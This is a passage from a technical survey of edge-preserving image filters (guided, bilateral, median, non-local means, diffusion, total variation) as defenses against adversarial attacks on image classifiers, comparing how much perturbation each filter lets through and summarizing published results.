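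Two kinds of perturbation still get through when the guide is clean. A constant shift changes the input's mean, and the output shifts with it. An attacker can also make the perturbation follow the guide's edges. For example, darkening the dark side of a 100-level step by 8 levels and brightening the bright side by 8 makes it a 116-level step, and the output's step is about 115. A clean guide blocks fine speckle but lets through broad shifts and changes of contrast. This is a real restriction, though nobody seems to have measured how much it hinders an attacker who knows about it.

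The larger difficulty is that different sensors record different things. Zhao and He note that guided filtering usually does badly when the structures in the guide and the input differ. One result is texture copying, in which a pattern from the guide appears in an output where it doesn't belong. *Joint Image Filtering with Deep Convolutional Networks* (2017) shows several filters copying the pattern of a floor mat onto a depth map, which records only distance. A mismatch can also erase detail. The letters on a road sign stand out in a color photograph but have no depth, so a filter guided by a depth map would treat the sign as flat and blur away the letters, which a classifier may need.

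Some filters are designed to resist such disagreements between the guide and the input. *Robust Guided Image Filtering* (2017) suppresses texture copying, but it can't restore small details that appear only in the guide. Zhao and He list others that work iteratively, including one that looks for structure common to both images. These filters would not have helped AdverseCleaner. Its guide and input came from the same attacked picture, so any perturbation left after the bilateral passes was in both.

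Most images that classifiers receive, such as uploads and web pictures, have no second sensor behind them anyway.

### A guide made by a network

A trained network could in principle produce a guide that contains the right edges and none of the noise. *Fast End-to-End Trainable Guided Filter* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) made this practical by turning the guided filter into a network layer. The filter consists of averages, multiplications and divisions, which all have derivatives, and the paper gives the gradients with respect to both the input and the guide. During training, the error in the final picture can therefore pass back through the filter and adjust the network that makes the guide, so nobody has to specify what a good guide looks like. Kornia, a software library for image processing in neural networks, now offers a guided filter that takes the guide and the input separately.

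Wu and colleagues designed their system for speed rather than defense. A network processes a shrunken copy of the picture, and the guided filter enlarges the result using the full-size picture as its guide. This ran 10 to 100 times faster than the alternatives, but an attacked picture also serves as the guide. Their learned guide would offer little protection. Two small layers, with a normalization step between them, compute each guide pixel from the colors of that same pixel. They can mix colors and change contrast, but they cannot average neighboring pixels, so they have no direct way to smooth out a speckle. The default λ of 10⁻⁸ also leaves the filter with almost no smoothing of its own.

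A network that takes in a wider neighborhood can do more. In the experiments on depth maps, the learned guide came to resemble an edge map of the main objects and blocked the floor mat's pattern. But an attacker can also target the network that makes the guide. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) demonstrates an attack on networks that produce the output picture directly. A small perturbation to a low-resolution photograph of a person with open eyes made the enlarged version look more like a different photograph with half-closed eyes.

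In the medical imaging system of Stimpel and colleagues, a network combines two scans of the same patient, for example two kinds of MRI, into a guide. The guided filter then uses this guide to produce the final image, and only the filter alters the scan that needs improvement. The system had two tasks, enlarging scans by a factor of four and removing noise.

Stimpel and colleagues attacked both scans at once, searching for a perturbation to each that would together cause a large error in the output. They penalized the Euclidean length of both perturbations. They attacked the complete system, including the filter, and a version retrained to produce the output image directly. They then normalized the perturbations, scaled them up and down, and measured the error.

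The filter limited the error, and it helped more as the attack grew stronger. At full strength, the output with the filter looked blurred but still natural, while the output without it was badly degraded. The filter also made it harder for the search to find effective perturbations. A separate test added increasing amounts of random noise to the high-resolution scan. Much less of the damage carried over into the output with the filter than without it.

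The blur follows from the formula. An attack that corrupts the guide stops it from rising and falling with the scan, so their covariance drops and the slope falls toward zero. The output then moves toward a local average of the scan, losing detail without adding false detail.

The same mechanism limits how much the network can improve an image. When the network enlarges a scan, the filter's input is a blurry enlargement that varies little within each window, so the guide can add only a little detail. On one set of MRI scans, the better of the two networks had an average error of 0.0076 with the filter and 0.0021 without it. On a second set, of X-ray and MRI projections, the errors were equal. More recent designs avoid this limit by using a network to estimate the slope and intercept directly, an approach that Shi and colleagues describe as the state of the art in 2021. But the slope then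 no longer depends on the covariance, so the formula doesn't prevent a network under attack from adding detail that the input lacks.

The evidence for the medical system is limited. Stimpel and colleagues had 21 pairs of scans and set aside two pairs of each type for validation and testing. They describe their attack as simple, and they used the same search settings with and without the filter. The filtered system may have been harder to attack partly because those settings suited it less well, so a tuned attack might narrow the gap.

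The result is also hard to apply to classification. Stimpel and colleagues measured how far the output was from the correct picture, and the filter helped most against large errors. An attacker who wants a wrong label may need to change the right pixels by only a few intensity levels. At a strong edge in an ordinary photograph, the covariance limit allows changes many times larger.

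## Bilateral, median and other edge-preserving filters

The guided filter applies a single slope to everything in a window, so it keeps speckle beside an outline along with the outline. Other edge-preserving filters use different rules to separate edges from noise, and each lets through a different kind of perturbation. Numbers without a named source in this section come from applying a filter's formula to a simple test pattern, usually the 8-level checkerboard used above, and are not measurements on real attacks.

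### The bilateral filter

The bilateral filter got its name from Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

qᵢ = (1/Wᵢ) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−(pᵢ − pⱼ)² / 2σᵣ²) · pⱼ

The first exponential is the spatial kernel, which shrinks as the distance dᵢⱼ between the two pixels grows. The second is the range kernel, which shrinks as the difference between their values grows. σₛ is the spatial width, σᵣ is the range width, and Wᵢ is the sum of the weights. Because the filter multiplies the two kernels, a pixel gets a large weight only if it is both nearby and similar.

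The table shows a 3-by-3 window at an outline where brightness jumps from 50 to 200, with the checkerboard added. The spatial width is 1 pixel and the range width is 25.5 levels, or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell shows a pixel's value and, in brackets, its weight relative to the center pixel.

| Dark side | Dark side | Bright side |
|---|---|---|
| 58 (0.37) | 42 (0.50) | 208 (0.00) |
| 42 (0.50) | 58 (1.00) | 192 (0.00) |
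| 58 (0.37) | 42 (0.50) | 208 (0.00) |

The pixel with value 192 is next to the center pixel but gets less than a millionth of the center pixel's weight. The output is 50.6, close to the original 50, whereas a plain average of the nine pixels would be 101.

With this range width and a larger window, the bilateral filter leaves about 10 percent of the checkerboard on a flat patch, close to the guided filter's 9 percent at the matching strength. Beside a strong, straight outline, the bilateral filter still leaves only 10 percent, because it averages only the pixels on the same side of the outline. The guided filter leaves about 73 percent there.

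Outlines in real images are often slopes or ridges rather than clean steps. Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues (2009) point out in *Bilateral Filtering* that on steep slopes, few neighboring pixels fall within the range width. The filter then averages few pixels and leaves much of the perturbation in place. At a sharp ridge, where brightness peaks without a jump, the filter averages pixels from both sides of the peak and blunts it.

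A large change to a single pixel survives the filter almost intact for the same reason. If an attacker changes one pixel in a flat patch by half the full range, the range kernel cuts every neighbor's weight to less than four millionths. The filtered value then comes almost entirely from the altered pixel, and more than 99 percent of the change remains. As a remedy, Paris and colleagues describe computing the range weights from a median-filtered copy of the image, so that the filter compares the neighbors with a typical local value instead of the corrupted one.

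The bilateral filter can amplify an attack on a faint outline if the brightness step across it is near the range width. With a spatial width of 4, the filter reduces a 40-level step to about 25 levels. If the attacker darkens the dark side by 8 levels and brightens the bright side by 8, the step becomes 56 levels. The filter then mixes the two sides much less and leaves a step of about 48 levels, so a 16-level change in the input changes the output by nearly 24 levels.

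A range width chosen for gray images is too narrow for color ones. Tomasi and Manduchi recommend measuring the difference between two pixels across all three color channels at once, which avoids odd-colored fringes around objects. But if the checkerboard is in all three channels, two neighboring pixels are then about 28 levels apart instead of 16, and with the same range width, 29 percent of the perturbation survives on a flat patch instead of 10 percent.

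Rules designed for ordinary camera noise also make the range width too narrow. Paris and colleagues cite a recommendation to set it to 1.95 times the standard deviation of the noise. For the gray checkerboard, that is 15.6 levels, and a filter with that width leaves about a quarter of the checkerboard in the image.

### The median filter

The median filter sorts the values in a window and outputs the middle one. For example, a 3-by-3 window in a nearly flat patch might contain 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 103, plus a center pixel that an attacker has set to 228. The fifth of the nine sorted values is 101, so the filter replaces 228 with 101, as it would any center value above 101.

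If the attacker raises three more pixels to 228, the output is still at most 103, because the median is then the largest of the five unaltered values. Raising a fifth pixel makes the median one of the altered values, so the output jumps to 228. In general, the filter blocks the attack until the attacker changes more than half of the pixels in the window in the same direction.

The median filter does badly against attacks such as FGSM, which change every pixel. For example, a perturbation might raise and lower alternate pixels of a flat patch in a checkerboard pattern. In a 3-by-3 window centered on a raised pixel, the center and the four corners are raised and the other four pixels are lowered, so the median is the raised value. The same happens with the signs reversed, so the filter leaves the checkerboard unchanged. Any larger window with an odd width gives the same result.

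A checkerboard of positive and negative errors is the worst case for a median filter, but random signs are not much better. If every pixel in a flat patch is 8 levels too high or too low, the median is also off by 8 levels, so the filter can rearrange the errors but cannot shrink them. With random signs and a 3-by-3 window, about 64 percent of pixels keep the sign the attacker gave them. Natural variation within the patch weakens this effect. The effect may help explain why the small median filter that Xu and colleagues tested did much worse against FGSM than against the Carlini-Wagner attack, although the FGSM perturbations were also larger.

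Beside a straight outline, the 3-by-3 median turns the checkerboard into a loss of contrast. Each window centered on the last dark column contains three bright pixels, which push the median up to the higher of the two dark values, so the whole column ends up 8 levels too bright. The first bright column likewise ends up 8 levels too dark.

The median filter keeps straight edges sharp but deletes lines one pixel wide and clips square corners, because they fill less than half of the window. A bilateral filter handles thin lines better. In one of Tomasi and Manduchi's photographs, a kitten's whiskers stay crisp though they are much thinner than the window, because the filter averages whisker pixels only with each other.

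Buades, Coll and Morel (2010) reach a similar conclusion for random noise in *Image Denoising Methods. A New Nonlocal Principle*. They group the median with filters that smooth along edges but not across them, and find through mathematical analysis that these filters preserve edges well but remove less noise from flat regions than a Gaussian blur does.

### Non-local means

The bilateral filter compares single pixels, which is fragile when those pixels are themselves noisy. Buades, Coll and Morel, in *A non-local algorithm for image denoising*, therefore compare whole patches:

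qᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) Σⱼ exp(−‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖² / h²) · pⱼ

Here Pᵢ is the patch around pixel i, ‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖² is the average squared difference between the two patches, h sets how much difference the filter tolerates, and Zᵢ is the sum of the weights. The weight doesn't depend on how far apart two pixels are, so the filter can average pixels from opposite sides of an image if their surroundings look alike. To save time, Buades and colleagues used 7-by-7 patches and searched only a 21-by-21 window around each pixel. On a 32-by-32 image, that window covers over 40 percent of the picture.

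The argument for the method depends on the noise being random. Random noise adds the same amount, on average, to the difference between any two patches, so the patches that were most alike before are still most alike afterward. An attacker can add noise without this property, such as a checkerboard. In a flat area, half the surrounding patches then match the central one exactly and the other half are reversed. The filter gives more weight to the exact matches, which all carry the same error.

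How much this matters depends on h. At h = 36, which gives the same tolerance as the bilateral filter above, 10 percent of the checkerboard survives. At h = 16, 46 percent survives, compared with about 5 percent of a random speckle of the same size. Buades and colleagues note that non-local means works best on repetitive textures, and a repeating perturbation is one such texture.

Details that occur only once cause the opposite problem. If nothing in the search window resembles a pixel's surroundings, the filter leaves the pixel nearly as it was, including whatever the attacker added. Single strong changes do not usually get this protection. One altered pixel is only one of 49 in its patch, so the patch still resembles its neighbors. If all 49 count equally, less than 1 percent of a half-range change survives at h = 36. (Buades and colleagues give the middle of the patch more weight, which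 would let more through.)

In tests with random noise, the method beat older filters. On one standard photograph, Buades and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 68, against 110 for total variation minimization and 129 for a close relative of the bilateral filter. On a second photograph, the figures were 292, 365 and 381. We can infer little about adversarial noise from these results, for the reason just given. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each pixel requires 441 comparisons of 49-pixel patches, or about 21,600 differences.

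### Anisotropic diffusion

Perona and Malik (1990), in *Scale-Space and Edge Detection Using Anisotropic Diffusion*, treat brightness like heat, which flows from hot places to cold ones until everything is even. Ordinary heat flow would blur the image, so they reduce the flow wherever neighboring pixels differ sharply. At each step, every pixel moves toward its four direct neighbors:

pᵢ ← pᵢ + η Σⱼ g(|pⱼ − pᵢ|) · (pⱼ − pᵢ)

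The step size η can be at most 1/4, or the calculation may become unstable. The conductance g is 1 for equal pixels and falls toward 0 as their difference d grows. Perona and Malik used two versions, which Erdem (2013), in *Nonlinear Diffusion*, sets out:

g(d) = exp(−(d/K)²) or g(d) = 1 / (1 + (d/K)²)

K is the contrast at which the flow begins to shut off. With K = 25, the first version gives a conductance of 0.66 across the checkerboard's 16-level differences and about one ten-millionth across a 100-level edge. At η = 1/8, the checkerboard's amplitude on a flat patch shrinks from 8 levels to 2.7 after one step and 0.1 after two. It shrinks slightly more slowly beside a strong outline, because one of the four neighbors contributes nothing, and 1.4 levels remain after two steps.

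The largest permitted step, η = 1/4, works poorly against a checkerboard pattern. At full conductance, it replaces each pixel with the average of its four neighbors, which all have the opposite error, so the pattern flips at every step and hardly fades.

Perona and Malik's scheme, like the bilateral filter, treats a strong isolated change as an edge. The first version of g lets essentially nothing flow out of a pixel that is brighter than its surroundings by half the full range. The second lets out a little over 2 levels in the first step, so the spike eventually disappears, but intensity also leaks across strong edges. Paris and colleagues report that a bilateral filter restricted to the four direct neighbors amounts to a version of Perona and Malik's scheme.

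Perona and Malik acknowledge that their method fails when noise produces steeper changes than the edges do. They also describe setting K automatically so that 90 percent of the brightness changes in the image fall below it. This gives an attacker some control over the filter, because speckle across a mostly flat image raises K, and a higher K blurs outlines the filter would otherwise have kept.

Diffusion can also sharpen edges. With the second version of g, the flow between two pixels increases with their difference up to K and then decreases. Erdem explains that this flattens slopes gentler than K and makes steeper ones steeper. A smooth gradient, such as shading on a cheek, may break into flat areas separated by false edges, an effect called staircasing. When a slope is close to K, small changes to the input can determine where those edges appear.

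### Total variation minimization

Total variation minimization, which Rudin, Osher and Fatemi introduced in 1992, has no window. It searches for the image u that gives the lowest value of

½ Σᵢ (uᵢ − pᵢ)² + α Σᵢ |∇uᵢ|

The first sum keeps the result close to the input p. The second is the total variation, the sum of all brightness changes between neighboring pixels, and α sets its weight. In the simplest version, |∇uᵢ| is the sum of the absolute horizontal and vertical differences at pixel i.

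This penalty allows sharp edges because a rise from 50 to 150 adds 100 whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 10. If the penalty squared the differences, the jump would add 10,000 and the ten steps only 1,000, so the best image would have ramps in place of edges. Total variation still penalizes wiggles, since every rise and fall adds to the sum.

The penalty also favors perfectly flat areas. Its pull on a difference stays equally strong as the difference shrinks to zero, so small differences disappear entirely and the image becomes a patchwork of constant regions with sharp boundaries. *Recent Developments in Total Variation Image Restoration* (Chan, Esedoglu and colleagues, 2004) lists staircasing, clipped corners and lost texture among the drawbacks.

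At α = 4 levels, total variation minimization removes the checkerboard on flat patches and beside a strong, straight outline. In a 32-pixel-wide image with one outline down the middle, the outline loses only half a level of contrast. Anisotropic diffusion does equally well on this test. But total variation minimization reduces each bump by a roughly fixed amount rather than a percentage, so large bumps mostly remain. A single pixel raised by half the full range loses 16 levels and keeps 87 percent of the change.

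By the same arithmetic, an attacker can hide a perturbation in strong texture. The filter reduces a checkerboard texture of 25 levels to 9. If the attacker adds 8 levels in the same pattern, the filter reduces the combined 33 levels to 17, so all 8 added levels survive even though the filter removes most of the original texture.

The effect also depends on shape. Chan and colleagues give the exact solution for a bright disk on a dark background, in which the disk loses contrast in inverse proportion to its radius and small disks disappear. With the formula above, the loss is 2α divided by the radius. At α = 4, an 8-level spot with a radius of 1 pixel vanishes, but one with a radius of 4 pixels keeps 6 of its 8 levels.

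If the first sum uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, whether a spot disappears depends on its size and shape but not on its brightness, which makes the method behave more like a median filter. Chan and colleagues report that this variant handles salt-and-pepper noise (isolated black and white pixels) better than the original.

Getreuer (2012), in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman*, notes that the problem has exactly one solution and that small changes to the input change it only slightly. The L2 distance between two outputs is never greater than the distance between their inputs, so total variation minimization cannot amplify a perturbation's L2 norm, whereas the bilateral filter can. Finding the solution takes many passes over the image. Simple gradient methods have trouble because the penalty is not differentiable where neighboring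 pixels are equal, as they are in most of the finished image.

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tested total variation minimization against attacks on ImageNet classifiers. They found it very effective, especially when they also trained the classifier on filtered images, though later attacks got around it. They attributed its effectiveness to its being non-differentiable and random. The objective above has a single solution and involves no chance, so the randomness must have come from another part of their procedure.

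### Comparing the filters

The table shows how much of four perturbations survives each filter. The first is the checkerboard on a flat patch. The second changes one pixel in a flat patch by half the full range. The third is the checkerboard right next to a strong, straight outline. The fourth is a set of stripes that rise and fall by 8 levels over 36 pixels.

All the percentages are calculated from the formulas for gray images. The guided filter uses r = 4 and λ = 0.01, and the bilateral filter uses a spatial width of 4 and a range width of 0.1. The median filter uses a 3-by-3 window, and non-local means uses h = 36 and equally weighted patches. Diffusion uses 64 steps with K = 25, η = 1/8 and the first conductance function, and total variation uses α = 4. These settings damage a clean picture by different amounts, so the table is not a ranking of the filters as defenses.

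| Filter | Fine and spread out | Sparse and strong | On edges | Smooth over a large area | Differentiable? | Work per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 9% | 24% | 73% | 81% | Yes | Four box averages, at any radius |
| Bilateral | 10% | Over 99% | 10% | 78% | Yes | About 290 weights; more for wider windows |
| Median | 100% | 0% | Becomes an 8-level shift on each side | Nearly 100% | Almost everywhere; the gradient goes to one pixel | Sorting 9 values |
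| Non-local means | 10% | Under 1% | 12% | 54% | Yes | About 21,600 differences |
| Anisotropic diffusion | 0% | 100% | 0% | 78% | Yes, through every step | 256 differences |
| Total variation | 0% | 87% | 0% | 80% | Almost everywhere, but with no simple formula | Many passes until the result settles |

The figures in the edge column are low only because the checkerboard's ups and downs cancel along the outline. If an attacker instead darkens the whole dark side of a strong outline and brightens the whole bright side, nothing cancels, and all six filters pass most or all of the added contrast.

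All six filters also leave more than half of the broad stripes. They leave a constant shift unchanged, because adding the same amount to every input pixel adds that amount to every output pixel. Buades and colleagues attribute the underlying difficulty to the assumption that images are smooth and noise is not.

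## Choosing the kernel and strength, and results against unaware attackers

A defender must choose a filter's settings without knowing how the attacker made the perturbation. A weak filter keeps accuracy on clean images high but leaves much of the perturbation. A stronger one removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the detail that the classifier relies on. Researchers have tried several ways of choosing the settings, and have tested them mostly against attackers who did not know about the filter.

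### Why leftover noise matters

Choosing the setting that brings the attacked picture closest to the original, pixel by pixel, can go badly wrong, as Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained two networks to remove adversarial noise from ImageNet photographs before Inception V3, a widely used classifier, labeled them. The first network compressed each picture through a bottleneck and rebuilt it, which lost fine detail. The second kept the detail by estimating the noise and subtracting it.

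Against an attack with a budget of 4 levels, the second network left only about 40 percent as much pixel error as the first. But Inception V3 correctly labeled only 20.0 percent of the second network's outputs, compared with 51.4 percent for the first network's and 14.5 percent with no denoising. At 16 levels, the second network removed more than 60 percent of the pixel error, but accuracy fell from 14.4 to 13.8 percent. The first network did more harm to accuracy on clean images, lowering it from 76.7 to 58.3 percent, while the second lowered it only to 75.3 percent.

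To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's response to each treated picture with its response to the clean one, layer by layer. The difference was small in the first layers and grew with each layer, much more than the difference caused by random noise did. By the last layer, it was close to the difference that the untreated attack produced.

The weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues suggests how this can happen. If a filter shrinks every pixel's change to 9 percent of its original size, the noise keeps the direction the attacker chose, and the change in any weighted sum of those pixels also shrinks to 9 percent. If the attack had moved the sum by twenty times what it took to flip the label, the remaining change is still nearly twice what is needed.

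Liao and colleagues then trained a denoiser to match the classifier's final outputs instead of the clean pixels. This raised accuracy on attacked images to 75.2 percent at 4 levels and 69.2 percent at 16, with clean accuracy at 76.2 percent. The denoised images had more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser had apparently learned to make changes that pushed the classifier back toward the right answer. A bilateral or median filter can't do this, because its formula doesn't depend on the classifier.

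Choosing the size of the kernel, the neighborhood a filter works on, involves the same tradeoff. Dang and Matsui (2020), in *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, attacked photographs of a vending machine, a keyboard and a computer mouse so that Inception V3 would label each one "street sign". They then applied Gaussian blurs and median filters 3 and 5 pixels wide. After an L2 attack on the mouse, the 3-by-3 median raised the probability of the correct label to only 17 percent, while the 5-by-5 median raised it to 79 percent. After L∞ attacks, the 5-by-5 median nearly eliminated the probability of "street sign" in all three pictures, but the probability of the correct label never exceeded 27 percent.

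The larger median also had very different effects on the clean photographs. It cut the classifier's confidence in the keyboard from 89 to 40 percent, probably because it erased the fine pattern of the keys, but raised confidence in the mouse from 72 to 92 percent. Three photographs are too few for a general rule about kernel size, but they illustrate how a setting that suits one picture can harm another.

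### Settings matched to the attack

Ratzlaff and Li (2018), in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, tuned a bilateral filter by hand for each attacked ImageNet picture. The best settings depended on the kind of attack:

- For iterative attacks such as Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which search for a very small perturbation, they used kernels 3 to 5 pixels wide, with both the spatial width and the range width at 0.5.
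- For one-step attacks such as FGSM, which change every pixel by the same amount, they used kernels 7 pixels wide and a spatial width of 3, with the same range width.

These settings have very different effects. Ratzlaff and Li scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, so a range width of 0.5 presumably means a quarter of the full range, or about 64 levels. The bilateral formula then implies that the small kernel leaves about a third of an 8-level checkerboard on a flat patch, while the large one leaves about 2 percent. But at a sharp outline where brightness jumps by 100 levels, the small kernel keeps 93 levels of the jump and the large one only 66.

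Ratzlaff and Li allowed L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, which is about 38 levels on the same scale. Neighboring pixels in a checkerboard pattern of that size differ by more than the range width, so even with the large kernel, the filter would leave about a third of the pattern.

With hand-tuned settings, three classifiers returned to their original label for 94.2 to 99.2 percent of attacked pictures. The rate was lowest for FGSM and highest for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The original label is the one the classifier gave the unattacked picture, whether or not it was correct.

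A defender could not use this procedure, because Ratzlaff and Li had to compare the new label with the one from before the attack to know when a setting worked, and a defender has only the attacked picture. Trying many settings per picture also gives the original label many chances to come up. The result shows that a suitable bilateral filter exists for nearly every attacked picture, but not how to find it without knowing the original label.

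Ratzlaff and Li therefore trained a small network to predict the kernel size and both widths from the picture. Its input included a map of how steeply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, since attacked pictures tend to have steeper changes than natural ones. For training, they collected up to ten working combinations of settings for each attacked picture. At test time, they used the combination the network rated highest.

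With these predicted settings, Inception V3's top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures for which its first choice is correct) was as follows:

| Attack | No filter | Predicted settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| FGSM | 30.1% | 71.0% |
| PGD | 0.2% | 71.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1% | 71.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.7% | 70.1% |
| L-BFGS, an early smallest-change attack | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| FGSM repeated with momentum | 0.1% | 63.1% |

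For four of the six attacks, accuracy on filtered attacked pictures is within two points of accuracy on filtered clean pictures, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the filter rather than the attack. On clean pictures, the classifier makes about a third more mistakes with the filter than without it. This may be partly because the filtering network was trained only on attacked pictures, so it had no examples of clean pictures that should be left unchanged.

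The test also favored the defense because the network had trained on the same kinds of attack. Ratzlaff and Li report a second, more generous measure, on which the filter "defeats" 94 to 98 percent of attacks on Inception V3. It counts any picture whose label changes from the attacker's, even if the new label is also wrong. They separately tested attackers who knew about the filter.

In *AdvFilter*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021) used a network to predict a separate kernel for every pixel, but they still faced the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet-style pictures, one version of their filter had a clean accuracy of 92.8 percent, slightly above the 91.3 percent without any filter, but its accuracy was only 0.4 percent under PGD with a budget of about 2.5 levels. Another version reached 52.5 percent at that budget and 29.8 percent at about 8 levels, but its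 clean accuracy was 79.1 percent. They found that robustness depended on how strong the attacks in the training pictures were, so their final design, AdvFilter, combines two filters and estimates the strength of the perturbation from the picture.

### Larger kernels in flat areas

A defender can also vary the kernel size within a picture, so that flat areas get more smoothing than outlines. Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) did this with ordinary Gaussian blurs in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*. They used a Sobel filter to measure how steeply brightness changes around each pixel, then applied the largest of three kernels where the change was weak and the smallest where it was strong. The kernels were 13, 7 and 3 pixels wide for satellite photographs 256 pixels wide, and 5, 3 and 1 pixels wide for CIFAR-10. A 1-pixel kernel leaves the pixel unchanged. They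 then reduced the blurred picture to a small set of well-separated colors.

Feng and colleagues chose the thresholds between kernels according to the attacker's budget. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can create a jump of at most 16 levels in a flat area. They set the first threshold at 20 so that such a false edge would still get the largest kernel. They set the second at 40 to partly protect faint real edges that the attacker had strengthened. Both thresholds are apparently on a scale where the strongest possible edge scores 255. The scheme relies on important outlines being stronger than anything the attacker can draw. Like the guided filter, it leaves the noise on those outlines almost untouched.

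Their accuracy figures are for attackers who knew about the filter, and mostly for adversarially trained classifiers, so they are not comparable with results against unaware attackers. Picture size mattered in those tests. Adding the blur to the color reduction raised robust accuracy under L∞ attacks from 45.2 to 53.3 percent on the satellite photographs, but lowered it from 76.5 to 73.3 percent on traffic signs only 32 pixels wide. A blur of a few pixels can merge the few small digits that distinguish one speed-limit sign from another.

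Wang, Jalalpour and Feng (2021), in *Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation*, replaced the Sobel map with a Canny edge detector, which marks each pixel as edge or non-edge. Their version sets the thresholds for each picture based on how many edges would appear by chance in pure noise. One remaining setting determines how many faint edges count. They then smoothed the image with four Gaussian kernels, 3 to 9 pixels wide.

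They compared this method with simpler filters on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using DeepFool and a repeated version of FGSM. The table shows how often two classifiers were right:

| Filter | Inception V3, DeepFool | Inception V3, repeated FGSM | ResNet-50, DeepFool | ResNet-50, repeated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 79.2% | 22.1% | 80.5% | 19.4% |
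| Gaussian blur, 5 by 5 | 88.3% | 76.5% | 88.7% | 77.2% |
| Edge map that keeps faint edges | 92.0% | 70.5% | 90.9% | 69.8% |
| Edge map that ignores faint edges | 90.4% | 81.9% | 87.8% | 78.7% |

Keeping faint edges worked best against DeepFool's tiny perturbations. Against repeated FGSM, the same setting did worse than a plain blur, presumably because it also kept the noise around those edges. Ignoring faint edges beat the plain blur on that attack by 5 points for one classifier and less than 2 for the other. The median filter's poor results against repeated FGSM fit the earlier calculation for errors spread over every pixel.

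Wang and colleagues picked their settings by accuracy on the same 2,000 pictures, which somewhat inflates the results. They don't report accuracy on clean pictures for any of the filters, so it is unknown how much the stricter setting lowers it. Inception V3 doesn't normally reach 92 percent even on clean ImageNet pictures, so the 2,000 were probably ones it had labeled correctly before the attack. Adding color reduction to a faster version of the method raised the Inception V3 results to 94.1 percent against DeepFool and 88.5 percent against repeated FGSM.

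### Small kernels applied repeatedly

A defender can also keep the kernel small and apply it several times. In *NCIS*, Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021) first attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with PGD at five budgets, cut 500,000 small patches out of the perturbations and computed the average change in each patch. The averages were close to zero, and upward and downward changes were about equally common. A blur should therefore cancel most of the perturbation, provided its kernel covers enough of it.

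They blurred each picture seven times with a Gaussian kernel 5 pixels wide. Successive Gaussian blurs combine into one wider Gaussian blur, here with a spatial width of about 1.8 pixels. One pass removes 95 percent of a checkerboard on a flat patch, so the repetition matters mainly for the coarser parts of the perturbation. For stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, one pass leaves 87 percent of the pattern and seven passes leave 39 percent. Seven passes also soften outlines, reducing a jump of 100 levels between two neighboring pixels to about 23.

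To recover some of the lost detail, Cha and colleagues added a neural network that estimates what the blur removed. The network has a blind spot, so it reconstructs each small block of pixels only from the surrounding pixels. Without the blind spot, a network trained on clean pictures would learn to copy its input and would then copy the attacker's noise too. They trained the network only on clean pictures and left the classifier unchanged. Their defense, NCIS, applies the combination of blur and network seven times.

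The next table shows results for ResNet-152, a large ImageNet classifier. The L∞ attacks had a budget of 16 levels, and the L2 attack had a budget of 5, which is a little over 3 levels per value if the attacker spreads it evenly. The attackers knew the classifier but not the filter.

| Filter | Clean | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ | Repeated FGSM with momentum, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
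| Reduced bit depth | 76.7% | 41.1% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Total variation | 69.8% | 59.2% | 17.4% | 9.3% |
| Gaussian blur, seven times | 63.3% | 60.7% | 44.9% | 24.3% |
| NCIS | 68.9% | 64.3% | 48.1% | 39.1% |

Total variation minimization, the edge-preserving filter in this comparison, nearly matched the repeated blur under the weaker L2 attack and kept clean accuracy more than six points higher. It fell far behind under the L∞ attacks. A stronger setting might have narrowed the gap, but it would probably also have lowered clean accuracy. NCIS did better than total variation under every attack with almost the same clean accuracy, so a learned reconstruction can improve the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, though it doesn't eliminate it.

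The near-zero averages come from attacks that don't account for the filter. These attacks don't optimize the perturbation to have a local average that survives blurring, but an attacker who knows about the blur could.

Cha and colleagues argue that the unaware attacker is the realistic case. If a company sells image classification over the internet, an attacker who has obtained both its classifier and its filter has, in their view, already broken into the whole system. This is a fair point about attackers who need the filter's code, but an attacker may only need to know what kind of filter is in use, as Carlini and Wagner showed with a 3-by-3 blur. Attackers can also submit pictures as customers and get answers from the filter and classifier together.

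NCIS was tested on commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Clarifai, using pictures on which attacks built on substitute models had completely changed the labels. Applying NCIS to the attacked pictures restored the original top label for 13 percent of them at Amazon and Microsoft, 20 percent at Google and 55 percent at Clarifai. It also changed the top label of 22 to 46 percent of clean pictures, so a company would accept it only if it expected many attacks.

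Repeating an edge-preserving filter has a different effect from applying a wider one, because each pass filters the output of the previous pass. Stalder and colleagues add random noise to bilateral filtering instead of relying on a stricter setting.

### A classifier prepared for the filter

The methods so far try to restore a picture for an existing classifier, except that Feng and colleagues mostly retrained theirs. A filter can also work with a classifier that is already harder to fool. In the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues organized, independent entrant Yerkebulan Berdibekov came fourth among 107 defenses by applying a 2-by-2 median filter to each picture and averaging the outputs of several adversarially trained classifiers.

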